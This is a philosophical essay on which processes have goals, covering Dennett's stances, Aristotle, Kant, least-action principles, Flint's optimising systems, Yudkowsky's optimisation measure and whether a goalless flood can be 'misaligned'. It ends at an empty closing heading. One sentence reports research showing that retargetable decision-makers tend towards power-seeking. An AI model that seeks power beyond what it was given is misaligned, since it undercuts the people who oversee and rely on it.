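# Which Processes Have Goals, and Which Systems Are Agents

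## What it means to say that something has a goal

People say that a river wants to reach the sea, that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and that a dog wants to go out. They talk the same way about bacteria, natural selection, markets and trained AI systems. All of these bring about some outcomes more reliably than others, and saying what they "want" is a quick way to name those outcomes. Whether any of them has a goal in more than this shorthand sense is an old question in teleology, the philosophical study of ends and purposes.

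The three sentences have the same grammar but describe very different facts. A dog that wants to go out scratches at the door. If nobody comes, it may try the back door or drop its lead on someone's foot, and it stops doing these things once it is outside. The thermostat can only close a switch when the room is colder than 20 degrees and open it when the room is warmer. Someone set the dial to 20, and that person is the one who will complain if the room stays cold. The river's water runs downhill, which in most places takes it to the sea. Where a ridge closes off the valley, the water collects in a lake and evaporates there, and the river does nothing different as a result.

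Most people would say that something in the dog makes the sentence about it true. For the thermostat, they might point to the setting or to whoever chose it. For the river, they could point to little except the slope. These answers are only a start, because the dog also consists of matter that obeys physical laws. A good account has to explain why physics seems to be a complete explanation for the river but not for the dog.

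In this report, a *process* is any sequence of physical changes, whether or not it has a goal, so rusting and a game of chess are both processes. A *force*, in the physicist's sense, is a push or pull that changes a body's motion, as gravity does to water. Storms and floods, which people commonly call "forces of nature", are processes in which many such forces act. A *goal* is an outcome that a system's behaviour is directed at, though what "directed at" requires is disputed. An *agent* is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. *Animism* is the attribution of spirits, minds or wills to natural things such as rivers and storms. An animist who says that the river wants the sea means it literally, whereas a plumber who says that water wants to find its own level is usually giving an *as-if description*, which treats a system as an agent but leaves open whether it is one.

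A *function* is what a part or a device is for. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), revised in 2026, lists what philosophers commonly require of a theory of function. The theory should distinguish functions from accidental usefulness, such as that of noses in holding up glasses, and it should allow for malfunction, since a heart that pumps badly is still supposed to pump. Something can have a function without having a goal. A doorstop's function is to hold a door open, but it does nothing to reopen a door that has swung shut.

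A goal that a thing has is also different from a purpose that someone gave it, though the two are easy to confuse. A chair's purpose comes entirely from the people who make it and sit on it. A guard dog has a purpose of that kind, since its owner keeps it to frighten burglars, but it also has wants of its own, and may take food from a burglar instead of guarding the house. The thermostat is harder to classify, because the householder chose its setting of 20 degrees, yet it keeps the room at that temperature even when the house is empty. Something with no goal at all can still do great harm, so "misaligned", a word for conflict with human values, can refer either to a thing's aim or only to its effects.

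### Three ways to predict a chess computer

One influential approach starts with the person describing the system. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how an opponent might predict a chess-playing computer's next move, and distinguished three strategies, which he called stances.

Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts what a machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. For the chess computer, this means following the input energy through every component until the machine prints its move. Dennett thought this would work in principle but would be pointless labour. The physical stance is more useful when a machine breaks. For example, studying the program of a flooded computer would not reveal that the computer cannot play.

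In the *design stance*, one predicts what a system will do by ignoring its materials and assuming that each part does its job. For example, a person who has a computer's program can predict its reply by working through the instructions by hand. The parts can be transistors and switches, multipliers and dividers, or larger units that generate strategies and test their consequences, and the prediction is the same if they all work. This stance already involves purpose, because describing a part by its job gives it a function.

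The *intentional stance* treats the system as rational and attributes beliefs and desires to it. ("Intentional" is a technical term for the way a belief or desire is about something, and does not mean "on purpose".) The opponent asks what the best move would be for a player that wants checkmate, must follow the rules and knows where the pieces are. If the computer also has information about the opponent's weakness for trading knights for bishops, the prediction should allow for that. This method is riskier than the other two because it assumes that the machine is working and that its design is good, so a flaw in the program can make the prediction wrong. But by 1971, Dennett thought, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and a human player's best hope was to treat the machine rather like a human opponent.

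The same person can switch between stances, taking the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it. Dennett thought it was misplaced to worry about whether the machine *really* has beliefs, because we predict the same move whether we call them beliefs or an information store.

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) went further in *True Believers*, arguing that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The strategy works on people and most mammals. It works a little on clams, which stay shut until they are "convinced" that the danger has passed, and on apple trees, since some varieties are more "cautious" than others about concluding that spring has come. It even worked on lightning. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the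 best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into second-best paths, so one can protect an underground pump by making another path more obvious.

If lightning has goals, it is hard to see what does not. Dennett raised this difficulty himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. We could suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This predicts that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett excluded the lectern because the story gives us no predictive power that we lacked before; we already knew what it would do and made up the beliefs to fit. The river does poorly by this test too, because a contour map shows where the water will go. Saying that the river "wants to reach the sea" adds nothing to the map and gives the wrong prediction for the closed valley. The electrician's remark was at least practical advice,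 but someone who knew the electrical properties of the two paths could have given the same advice without mentioning goals. A human playing against the chess program, however, has no workable way to predict its moves except by treating it as having goals.

This seems to make having a goal depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett answered that observers are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it then succeeds is an objective fact. Philosophers still disagree about whether that success reveals anything real in the system.

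### Aristotle, the mechanists and Kant

To an Aristotelian, the sentence about the river would have been close to ordinary physics. In the *Physics*, Aristotle held that animals, plants and the simple bodies (earth, fire, air and water) have within themselves a source of motion and rest, so that fire, for example, rises by nature. A bed has no such source except insofar as it is made of wood, and he reports Antiphon's remark that if a planted bed sprouted, wood would come up and not another bed. In the physics that grew from this, each element had a natural place and returned there when displaced, and later followers spoke of its appetite to return.

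Aristotle counted ends among the causes of things. One can explain a statue by its bronze, its form or its sculptor, and a man's walk by the health he takes it for. Health, in this example, is what came to be called a final cause. Aristotle held that the last stage of a process is an end only if it is also the best, so he thought a poet absurd for treating a man's death as the end for which he was born. By that standard, the mouth of a river is not a goal merely because the river stops there.

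Aristotle took seriously the view that nature works by necessity alone. On this view, rain falls because vapour cools, and the corn grows as a result, but the rain does not fall for the corn's sake. Front teeth might come up sharp in the same way, and creatures with badly arranged parts might have died out. Aristotle replied that teeth come up like this always or nearly always, that coincidences are rare, and that whatever is not coincidence must be for an end. The last step is weak because winter rain is regular too, as he says in the same passage, so regularity alone would give the rain a purpose. His point that purpose does not require thought holds up better, since spiders spin webs and plants send their roots downwards without deliberating. Plato had placed the source of nature's ends outside natural things, in a divine craftsman, whereas for Aristotle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of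 Philosophy explains, they were internal to the organism.

The mechanists of the seventeenth century removed purposes from physics. In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Descartes refused to explain natural things by the purposes that God or nature may have had in making them. He said that people should not presume to share in God's plans, and should look instead for efficient causes, the ones that bring a thing about. In *A Free Enquiry into the Vulgarly Received Notion of Nature* (1686), Boyle attacked the habit of speaking of Nature as if it had a mind of its own. He saw the world as an impersonal machine built by a personal God. Neither man denied that there were purposes, but they attributed them to God rather than to things like water and fire. Boyle still thought that purposive explanations of living things were compatible with mechanical ones. But a river's flow was now explained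 by weight and slope, without reference to the sea as its goal.

Organisms were hard to treat this way, and Kant tried to explain why in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790). One of his examples was rivers, which carry soil to the coast and so enlarge the land on which plants can grow. He asked whether this is a purpose of nature, since it is so useful to people, and found no ground for saying so. Land life gains at the expense of sea life, and being useful to something else makes a thing a purpose of nature only if that something else is already a purpose. He called such usefulness merely relative purposiveness.

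A tree is, in Kant's phrase, "both cause and effect of itself". It produces other trees of its kind, and it grows by turning what it absorbs into its own sort of material. Its parts also sustain one another. The tree grows leaves and the leaves keep the tree alive, so repeatedly stripping them kills it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* describes his contrast with a watch, in which each wheel is there for the sake of the whole, but no wheel produces or maintains another.

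Kant sometimes says that organisms are natural purposes and sometimes only that we must regard them as such, as that entry notes. In *Critique of Judgment §§75-77* he carefully distinguishes the claim that only a cause acting on intentions could have produced a tree from the claim that human minds cannot make sense of a tree in any other way. He asserted only the second. He treated purpose in nature as a regulative principle, meaning a rule for how to investigate an object rather than a finding about it. He thought it absurd to hope for another Newton who would explain a blade of grass by laws that no intention had ordered, but equally presumptuous to declare that nature contains no such mechanism. Darwin's theory of natural selection later explained how organisms come to fit their surroundings without a designer, which makes Kant's prediction about another Newton look rash. Darwin's contemporaries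 still disagreed about whether he had rid biology of purposes or revived them.

### Where a goal might lie

Present-day answers differ in where they locate the goal. One group locates it in the describer's stance, so that a system has a goal to the extent that treating it as having one helps predict its behavior. Dennett's theory is the leading example. Kant's view is a partial precursor, though he thought we cannot help judging organisms this way, while Dennett made it a matter of choice. On such a view, saying that a thermostat has a goal is true enough for a householder but adds nothing for an engineer who has the wiring diagram. Critics tend to object to this dependence on the describer.

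Another family of theories is based on how a system is organised or how it came to be. In 1943 Norbert Wiener and colleagues identified purpose with control by negative feedback, in which a system responds to its distance from some state by reducing that distance. Organisational theories, which are close to Kant's tree, require a part to help maintain the whole that maintains it, as the heart pumps the blood that feeds it. Selected-effects theories are historical and hold that hearts are for pumping because pumping caused hearts to spread or persist. The thermostat passes Wiener's test, fails the organisational one and has no ancestors in the relevant sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a well-known objection to the historical version, that William Harvey correctly identified functions of bodily organs two centuries before the theory of natural selection. Ruth Millikan,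 who defends that version, replies that it is a theory of what functions are, not of what Harvey had in mind. Both the organisational and the historical theories are primarily theories of function, so anyone who wants to derive goals from them needs a further argument.

On the remaining family of accounts, a system has a goal if it reaches the same outcome from many starting points and gets back on course after a disturbance. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomic" in 1958 for living systems that behave in this goal-directed way. These accounts are attractive because one can test for the behaviour by pushing the system and watching what it does, without first settling what goes on inside it or where it came from. The dog and the thermostat pass easily, but a ball at the bottom of a bowl also comes back when someone pushes it.

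## A ball in a valley and a cap on a bottle

Nobody thinks a ball wants to be at the bottom of a bowl, so an account of goals that counts the ball as having one needs either a stricter test or a good reason to include it. Physics has many similar cases, and some sound more purposeful. According to MathPages' *Stationary Paths*, Hero of Alexandria explained the reflection of light by what light "prefers" to do. Pierre de Fermat wrote in 1657 that "Nature always acts by the easiest means" (quoted in QuarkNet, 2025).

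Fermat's idea made a prediction, so it was more than a manner of speaking. Descartes, who wanted no purposes in physics, had derived the law for the bending of light by assuming that light travels faster in a denser medium. Fermat's derivation required light to travel slower there. Two centuries later, Fizeau and Foucault measured the speeds and confirmed Fermat's prediction.

### Least time and least action

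According to Fermat's principle of least time, a ray of light between two points takes the quickest route. In air alone, that route is a straight line. If the ray starts in air and ends in water, where light is slower, a bent route is quicker. Michael Fowler's lecture notes *Fermat's Principle of Least Time* repeat Richard Feynman's comparison with a lifeguard who runs three times faster than he swims and must reach a swimmer some way along the shore. The lifeguard should run further along the beach than the straight line would take him, because that shortens the swim.

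Suppose that the ray starts at height a above the water, ends at depth b below it, and travels a horizontal distance l in all. It crosses the surface at horizontal distance x from the start. Light travels at speed c/n in a medium with refractive index n, so the whole trip, as a City College of New York worksheet (2026) sets it out, takes the time

t = n₁√(a² + x²)/c + n₂√(b² + (l − x)²)/c

At the quickest crossing point, a tiny change in x makes no difference to t. Setting the derivative of t to zero gives

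n₁ · x/√(a² + x²) = n₂ · (l − x)/√(b² + (l − x)²)

The two fractions are the sines of the angles between the ray and the vertical, above and below the surface. The condition is therefore n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂, which is Snell's law of refraction. A ray that meets water (n is about 1.33) at 45 degrees continues at about 32 degrees.

This was mysterious to people who, like Newton, thought of light as a stream of particles, because a particle would apparently have to work out the quickest route before setting off. The wave theory removed the mystery, because it doesn't require anything to compare the routes. On Fowler's account, light waves pass through every crossing point. Waves that cross far from the quickest point arrive out of step with their neighbours and cancel out. Close to the quickest point, the delay grows only with the square of the distance from it, so the waves there arrive nearly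 in step and add up to a bright ray.

This explanation also shows that "least" is not quite the right word. Waves reinforce one another along a route when neighbouring routes take almost the same time, whether or not that time is the shortest. Physicists call such a route stationary. For example, when a lamp sits at one focus of an elliptical mirror, all routes that reflect once and reach the other focus have the same length, so none is quicker than the others.

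Mechanics has a principle of the same form, which the lecture notes *Geometric Optics* describe as the exact analogue of Fermat's. Its traditional name is the principle of least action. The action is a number that one calculates for a body's whole path. At each moment one takes the body's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, a difference known as the Lagrangian, L, and one adds this up over the duration of the trip:

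S = ∫ L dt

In *When action is not least*, Gray and Taylor (2007) state the principle for a body that starts and finishes at fixed places and times. They compare its actual path with slightly different paths between the same two events. The action is stationary along the actual path, which means that small changes to the path leave the action unchanged to first order.

The path followed by a moving object, such as a thrown stone, often does not have the least action of those available. Gray and Taylor show that the action is a minimum for short enough paths, while for many longer ones it is lower than on some neighbouring paths and higher than on others. It is never a true maximum. They compare this with lines on a globe. A line from the north pole down a meridian is the shortest route to any point before the south pole. If the line continues past the south pole and up the other side, it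 is still as straight as a line on a globe can be, but a rubber band lying along it would slip round to a shorter route if someone pulled the whole band aside. Lagrange wrote that the action could be a maximum, and Gray and Taylor admit to having made the same mistake. Kassner (2018), in *The principle of stationary action*, offered a counterexample after arguing with people who insisted that particles always follow the path of least action.

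The stone's destination also comes from whoever sets the problem. A physicist picks the landing place and time, then calculates the path that joins them to the throw. Suppose a gust of wind knocks the stone to the left. It lands further to the left, and its path from the end of the gust to the new landing place has stationary action, as the old path would have had. The stone does nothing to get back to the old landing place, whereas a dog knocked off course while running towards a dropped sausage would turn back towards it.

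In fact, one can derive the stone's motion without mentioning where it ends up. Add a small wiggle η(t) to its path x(t), with η equal to zero at both ends. For a stone of mass m and potential energy V(x), the action changes to first order by

δS = ∫ (m x′η′ − V′(x) η) dt = −∫ (m x″ + V′(x)) η dt

where x′ is the stone's velocity, x″ its acceleration and V′(x) the slope of the potential energy. The second form comes from integrating by parts. The change is zero for every possible wiggle only if m x″ = −V′(x) at every moment, and this is Newton's law that mass times acceleration equals force. The force on the stone now is enough to determine what it does next.

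### Flint's optimising systems

Unlike the stone, a ball in a valley ends up at the bottom even if someone pushes it on the way down. *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines optimising systems by this kind of behaviour. An optimising system tends to evolve towards one of a set of configurations, the *target configuration set*, from any starting point in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps tending towards the same target set when something disturbs it. The system includes everything involved, so on a building site it includes the builders as well as the bricks.

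Flint gives the example of a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts from a guess, x, works out the slope of the function (x² − 2)² at that point, takes a small step downhill and repeats. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct for the change and the final answer is the same. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a variable they were using. Flint compares the program with a team building a house in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If an intruder removes some walls at night, the builders will put them back the next day, though the house will take longer to finish.

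The ball in the valley also counts. It can start anywhere on the slopes, and pushing it or changing its speed makes no difference to where it finally rests. Turning it into a cube would. Billiard balls in motion on a table do not count, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest, and there is no small set of arrangements that they reach regardless. A satellite does not count either, since a nudge puts it into a new orbit and it has no tendency to return to the old one. (Later in the essay Flint gives a satellite as an example of a system that settles into a cycle of target states, which contradicts this. The earlier verdict is the better one.)

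A tree counts as an optimising system, and it is much harder to divert from its target than the ball. If someone moves the soil, strips leaves, cuts off branches or even cuts through the trunk, the tree will often grow back towards full size. The target set contains many trees with branches in different places, but it is still tiny compared with all the ways of arranging the same atoms. Flint answers the suggestion that a tree cannot "really" be optimising without an intention by saying that people expect a central mind because they believe they have one. He leaves open whether optimisation needs intentions.

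Flint compares optimising systems in three respects. One is *robustness*, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. A barrier across the valley's slope would stop a ball rolling by itself, but a good enough robot with the task of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over. Flint places the ball and the robot in a series of increasingly robust systems, with no sharp line between them. But the robot adds weaknesses, since cutting a wire or flipping a single bit in its memory could disable it.

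*Duality* is how far one can separate the part of a system that does the optimising from the part it works on. A robot is easy to separate from the vase it moves, but a tree can't be divided this way. Even its DNA can't be singled out as the optimising part, because DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell, and damage to the copy in one cell hardly affects the tree.

*Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target that it would be just as good at reaching. Changing a few of the robot's memory registers would make it move the vase to another corner of the room. No change that small would make the ball roll somewhere else. The tree is in between, because growing leaves of a different shape would require the same edit to the DNA in all of its cells.

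A review posted under Flint's essay pointed out that the clause about disturbances adds nothing to the definition. A disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin only gives it a new starting point, and the definition already covers every starting point in the basin. This seems right, but the clause is still a useful reminder of how to test a system. An observer learns very little from watching one ball roll to the bottom, and more from moving it and seeing it get there anyway.

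### Eight bits without an aim

Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a way to put a number on optimisation, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a list of possible outcomes and a ranking of them from best to worst, which is supposed to be the optimiser's own. One counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that happened, and compares this with the total:

bits = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

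For example, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) considers someone who gets the second best of eight outcomes. Two outcomes are at least that good, so the score is log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. Each additional bit halves the chance that a random choice would do as well.

A valley can be divided into 1,024 cells of equal size. Wherever a ball starts, it always comes to rest in one of the four lowest cells, which tie for best. A random choice of cell would do as well once in 256 tries, the same odds as eight heads in a row from a fair coin, so the ball scores log₂(1,024/4) = 8 bits. It gets this score even though nothing in the valley has a goal.

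The ball's score depends on a ranking that someone has to choose. If higher cells were better, every cell would be at least as good as the ones where the ball stops, and the score would be zero. The score also depends on which alternatives are counted. Adding a neighbouring plateau of another 1,024 cells, which the ball never visits, raises the score to 9 bits, although the ball moves exactly as before. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) makes a similar complaint about describing a good solution as one that would take a million random tries to match, because it is not clear what a random try is.

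Yudkowsky knew that a high score is not enough to show that a mind was at work. Suppose a coin is flipped 30 times and the results look random. Anyone can claim afterwards that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, and ranking it above all others gives the result a score of 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore added two conditions for taking Dennett's intentional stance towards a system. First, knowing what the supposed mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of what happens. Second, no description that avoids talk of optimisation should be better. If a coin always lands heads, "the coin always comes up heads" is enough, and the description doesn't need to mention what the coin wants.

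The ball fails the second condition. "It rolls downhill and friction stops it" explains both where the ball ends up and how it gets there. Talk of optimisation is more useful when we can predict the end but not the steps, as with a strong chess player who will probably win but whose next move we can't predict. Yudkowsky admits that this depends on what the observer knows, and that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict a human brain as a mechanism and never need the intentional stance. Dennett's theory raised the same difficulty, and counting bits does not remove it.

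A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay also pointed out a statistical weakness. If any optimiser in some setting would score at least 100 bits, a result worth 10 bits would be evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone would produce a result at least that good only once in 1,024 tries. To learn whether an optimiser was at work, one has to compare how probable the result is with an optimiser and without one.

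### The bottle cap objection

Daniel Filan raised a simpler problem, which Flint's essay discusses. A screw cap keeps the water in a bottle. Without it, the molecules could spread through the room, where they have vastly more possible arrangements than inside the bottle. If optimising means making an otherwise improbable outcome happen, the cap is a very strong optimiser. If the bottle is in a cupboard with a thousand times its volume, a naive count gives the cap about ten bits for every molecule of water, which is absurd for a rigid piece of plastic.

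Filan's other example was the human liver. A person whose liver stopped working could not earn money, so their bank balance would be much lower. A working liver therefore makes a high bank balance far more likely, but it would be silly to say that the liver is optimising for money.

Flint answers that the capped bottle is not an optimising system because the water starts in the bottle and stays there, so it never moves from a larger set of arrangements into a smaller one. If someone takes a molecule out, nothing brings it back. A rock on a beach also holds together without having converged on anything. This answer deals with the cap and shows how the two approaches differ. Yudkowsky asks how improbable the result is, while Flint asks whether the system recovers when disturbed.

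Flint rejects the question in the liver's case. The person and the surrounding economy together form an optimising system for money, and the liver is a necessary part of it, but there may be no answer to which part is "the optimiser". Flint compares this to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. The reply is convincing for the liver but would be a poor one for a robot moving a vase, because the robot is clearly separate from the vase and anyone who wanted to stop the vase moving would be right to target the robot.

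Another way to exclude the cap is to argue that describing it as a rigid disc with a screw thread predicts everything it does, so there is no reason to mention optimisation. This works for caps, but the liver is too complicated for such a short description. Alternatively, one could require an optimiser to sense the state of something and have more than one possible response to it. The cap senses nothing and has no options. The liver responds to the chemistry of the blood and not to its owner's bank account, which is at least a reason to connect it with health rather than wealth.

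Another repair is to consider a wider range of circumstances. Imagine an intelligent bottle cap that is determined to stay on and has mechanical arms to help it. This cap and an ordinary one both keep the water in while the bottle stands on a shelf, but only the ordinary cap comes off when a thirsty person picks up the bottle. The difference is real but one of degree, and someone still has to decide which circumstances to include.

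The cap's manufacturer wanted the water to stay in and made the cap for that purpose. This explains why it seems natural to say that the cap is *for* something, but on this account the aim is the manufacturer's, as with a chair.

The most ambitious repair would be to look inside the system. You can tell by reading the square-root program, without running it, that each step brings the guess closer to the answer. A general test of this kind would be useful for programs that might do damage when run, but no such test is accepted yet. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, reports that there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimising system and lists the bottle cap among the difficult cases.

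### Whether water running downhill optimises

Some people count nearly everything as an optimisation process. In the LessWrong discussion *Could markets be called optimization processes*, Tim Tyler maintained that the whole world is one, and that water flowing downhill is one too. When another participant asked what the water was optimising, Tyler answered entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what one can see. He argued that the laws governing individual molecules work equally well forwards and backwards, so they allow water to run uphill as well as down. The statistics of huge numbers of molecules explain why it runs down.

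Tyler's opponent replied that a quantity can go up steadily without anything optimising it, as a country's economic output may. On this view, Tyler had watched what the water did and then made up an objective to fit. Someone else pointed out that biologists and economists do much the same. Biologists work out what fitness is by seeing which organisms survive and reproduce, and economists infer people's preferences from their choices. If inferring an objective from behaviour ruled out optimisation, it would rule out these standard examples as well as the water.

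The person who made this point still thought water was different, because it lacked "retargetability". If the environment changes, natural selection can take a population in a new direction through the same mechanism. A person whose tastes change will make different choices by the same kind of reasoning. It is much harder to see how to give flowing water a different "downhill". The same participant was willing to count iron balls rolling on a table with magnets underneath as an optimisation process, because one can tune where the balls end up.

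Tyler was not persuaded. He said that water can perform gradient descent on any one- or two-dimensional function, presumably if someone shapes the surface to match. He also complained that retargetability seemed to be his opponent's own invention, not a recognised condition.

Tyler is right that one can shape the surface, but shaping it is most of the work of changing where the system ends up. Someone who wants water in a new field has to dig a channel all the way there, whereas someone who wants Flint's robot in a new corner only changes a few numbers, and the robot still has to find its way round the furniture. Flint's requirement that the change be microscopic captures this difference well. A sluice gate is an awkward case, because a small movement of the gate can send a stream down a different ditch, but only to places that a ditch already reaches. In response to the complaint that nobody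 else used the condition, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) have since made retargetability a formal property of decision-making functions and shown that it is sufficient to produce power-seeking tendencies.

The argument about water came up again in *Seq Rerun: Aiming at the Target* (2012), another LessWrong thread. One participant wanted a definition that included human minds, evolution and the chess computer Deep Blue but excluded a rock on the ground and water running down a hill. Someone suggested treating optimisation as a hypothesis that needs evidence. Water would provide such evidence if it avoided small hollows and steered itself to the lowest place on Earth. The first participant answered that water might be optimising for settling in small hollows, in which case it does extremely well. The reply was that gravity explains the water's movement more simply, and also explains the motions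 of the planets.

Another proposal was to watch a process in many different systems and keep only the outcomes that it favours in all of them. If these outcomes form a narrow target that correctly predicts what happens in a new system, there are good grounds for calling the process optimisation. Its proposer accepted that gravity would qualify as a weak optimiser for bringing masses closer together. The sceptic replied that gravity looks very powerful if its target is defined as making mass move in straight lines through curved spacetime. The measured strength of optimisation therefore depends partly on how the target is worded. The proposal is still an improvement on naming the target afterwards, because a prediction about a new system can turn out to be wrong.

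### Where the border runs

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that the observer plays a larger part than this. Samengo begins, much as Flint does, with systems that go from many possible starting states to few final ones. A football can start anywhere in the stadium and end up in the goal. Someone who sees only the ball in the net cannot tell where it was before, and in this sense the entropy of the system has fallen. Samengo argues that, conversely, whenever a system's entropy falls, one can call its final states a goal.

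But the basic laws of physics are reversible. A complete description of the universe at one moment would be enough to work out its entire past, so information about the starting state cannot vanish. It can only move outside the system the observer is describing.

For the ball in the valley, it takes 10 bits to specify one of 1,024 starting cells and 2 bits to specify one of the 4 final cells. The other 8 bits (the same 8 as in Yudkowsky's measure) have gone into tiny movements of molecules in the grass and air, which warmed slightly as they slowed the ball. Without friction, the information would stay in the ball's motion, and the ball would roll back and forth across the valley forever.

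Samengo's own example is James Clerk Maxwell's thought experiment. A gas fills two chambers with a small door between them. A demon watches the molecules and opens the door only for those going from right to left, until all the gas is on the left. An observer who looks only at the gas could say that it wants to shrink. But the demon had to record where each molecule was, so the information has moved from the gas to the demon's memory. If the observer counts the demon and its memory as part of the system, the entropy stays constant and the apparent goal disappears.

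The demon can do this with almost no energy as long as it has blank memory to fill. Wiping the memory for another round takes energy, so a system that reaches its goal repeatedly needs a supply of order and somewhere to put its waste. An animal, for example, takes in glucose and oxygen and gives off carbon dioxide, water and heat. Samengo says that goal-directed systems in general need a metabolism in this broad sense, whether or not they are alive.

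From this Samengo concludes that observers construct purposeful agents by choosing where to draw borders, and that such agents do not exist in themselves: "Components know nothing, observers do." A plant seems to strive upwards because people count each spring's growth as part of the plant, but not the dirt left on the ground each autumn. A species seems to improve because people leave out the corpses of the members that failed.

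Part of this argument is convincing, and it exposes a gap in Flint's definition. Flint describes an optimising system as physically closed. In a completely closed system, described molecule by molecule, two different starting states never merge into one, so a large basin could never shrink to a smaller target. Flint's examples work because a "configuration" of the ball and the valley leaves out what the molecules in the grass are doing, and someone has to decide what to leave out.

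Whether a system seems to have a goal depends on the world as well as on where the observer draws the border. If an observer tracks only the ball's position, the ball does settle at the bottom, but the satellite does not return to its old orbit when its position is tracked in the same way. Samengo accepts that both observers and the world contribute, and that observers see purpose where it gives them an easy way to make good predictions, rather than wherever entropy falls. If the demon sometimes stopped working, someone who believed that the gas wanted to shrink would make wrong predictions at those times.

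The larger problem is that Samengo's test attributes goals to too many systems. A hot cup of coffee loses entropy as it cools, and cups that start at many different temperatures all end at room temperature. If someone reheats the coffee, it cools again. The coffee therefore has a goal by Samengo's test, and probably by Flint's as well.

One response is to accept this. In dynamical systems theory, an *attractor* is a set of states that a system moves towards from the surrounding region, and Flint says that his own concept is very close to that of an attractor. *Defining optimization* holds that attractors do represent optimisers, even if dull ones, and that the more interesting optimisers are the ones people call agents. Flint similarly says that a tree is an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent, whereas a robot with the goal of moving a ball to a particular place is both.

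Flint does not explain what the robot has that the tree lacks, as the review under his essay complained. The reviewer thought the difference was learning, which lets an agent bring about an outcome in a range of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The ball gets to the bottom of a smooth valley, but on rougher ground it stops in the first hollow, and it will stop there again the next time. The reviewer also thought that if optimisation were all that mattered, pandemics and runaway global warming would belong in the same category as the risks from AI, although they need very different solutions.

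## A river in flood, and whether something without goals can be misaligned

Floods, pandemics and runaway warming can kill thousands of people without anything aiming at their deaths. Whether a flood is "misaligned" depends on what the word means. The term comes from work on AI, where it usually describes a system whose goals conflict with those of the people it affects, so it sounds odd when applied to a river.

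In an online exchange that began with the dangers of scientific research, two people disagreed about whether something without goals can be misaligned. One thought that research as a whole resembled a rogue superintelligence, because it was opaque, its capabilities kept growing and nobody could guarantee that it would never produce a catastrophe. The other objected that "aligned" and "misaligned" apply to things that pursue goals, which people can make safer by giving them better goals or by making them less agentic. On this view, a dangerous thing that isn't an agent is not misaligned, and its danger needs a different explanation.

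The first participant answered that agents are processes too, then asked whether a river in flood was misaligned. The question was meant to sound silly and so support the other side, by showing that talk of alignment is a rule of thumb that works only in some contexts. But in a later addition to the same comment, the participant rejected this example. The participant now argued that all natural forces are misaligned because they are indifferent to what people value, and that calling them misaligned doesn't mean treating them as agents, which would be animism.

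### Testing the argument from indifference

The reply runs several claims together. In order, they are:

1. Everything physical is a process, and this includes people, whose brains and bodies stay active until they die.
2. So no real division separates agents from processes, and a person only appears to be a single, unified agent.
3. So a process might have goals even if nobody would take it for an agent.
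4. Natural forces are indifferent to human values.
5. Whatever is indifferent to human values is misaligned with them.
6. So natural forces are misaligned, although they are not agents.

Claim 1 is true, or nearly so, but Claim 2 doesn't follow from it. Agents could be one kind of process among many, just as whirlpools are one kind of moving water. In a more careful version of the idea, SJ_Beard borrows from Derek Parfit's account of personal identity and treats agency as a useful summary of other facts about how a system makes decisions and acts on them. Those facts still differ between a dog and a river, since a dog tries the back door when nobody opens the front one.

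Claim 3 is a fair warning, since a thermostat may have a goal of some sort even though few people would take it for an agent. But the fact that a process might have goals is no evidence that a river does. The conclusion doesn't depend on this claim, because the conclusion is that natural forces are misaligned without being agents. The first three claims only make it feel less strange to apply a word for agents to a process.

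Claim 4 is true only if "indifferent" means that human values make no difference to what the water does. An official who throws away a petition after reading it is indifferent in another sense, because the official knows what the signers want and gives it no weight. A river can't know or weigh what people want. The same rain on the same ground produces the same flood whether the valley contains a hospital or nobody at all. People can change a river by building a dam, but the concrete would change the flow in the same way whatever its builders had wanted.

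The argument fails for aims at claim 5. Something is *misaligned in aim* if it has a goal that conflicts with someone's values. A river without a goal can't have a conflicting one, and its indifference is just the absence of any goal in the matter.

Something is *misaligned in effect* if it produces outcomes that conflict with someone's values, whether or not it has a goal. Being indifferent to those values doesn't guarantee such outcomes, because an indifferent process can also benefit people, as sunlight does when it ripens wheat. The same process can do both. The river that floods a town this year watered its fields last year, and gravity pulls the floodwater into people's cellars but also holds down the air they breathe.

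The argument is easy to repair, though. The flood drowned people who wanted to live. Anything that produces outcomes that conflict with someone's values is misaligned in effect with those values, so the flood was misaligned in effect. The participant was right that this isn't animism, because the argument doesn't assume the river has a mind. An animist would add that the river was angry, or that someone had failed to show it the respect it was owed.

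Both people in the exchange could have been right, because a dangerous non-agent never has misaligned aims but very often has misaligned effects.

### Whether the word then means only "harmful"

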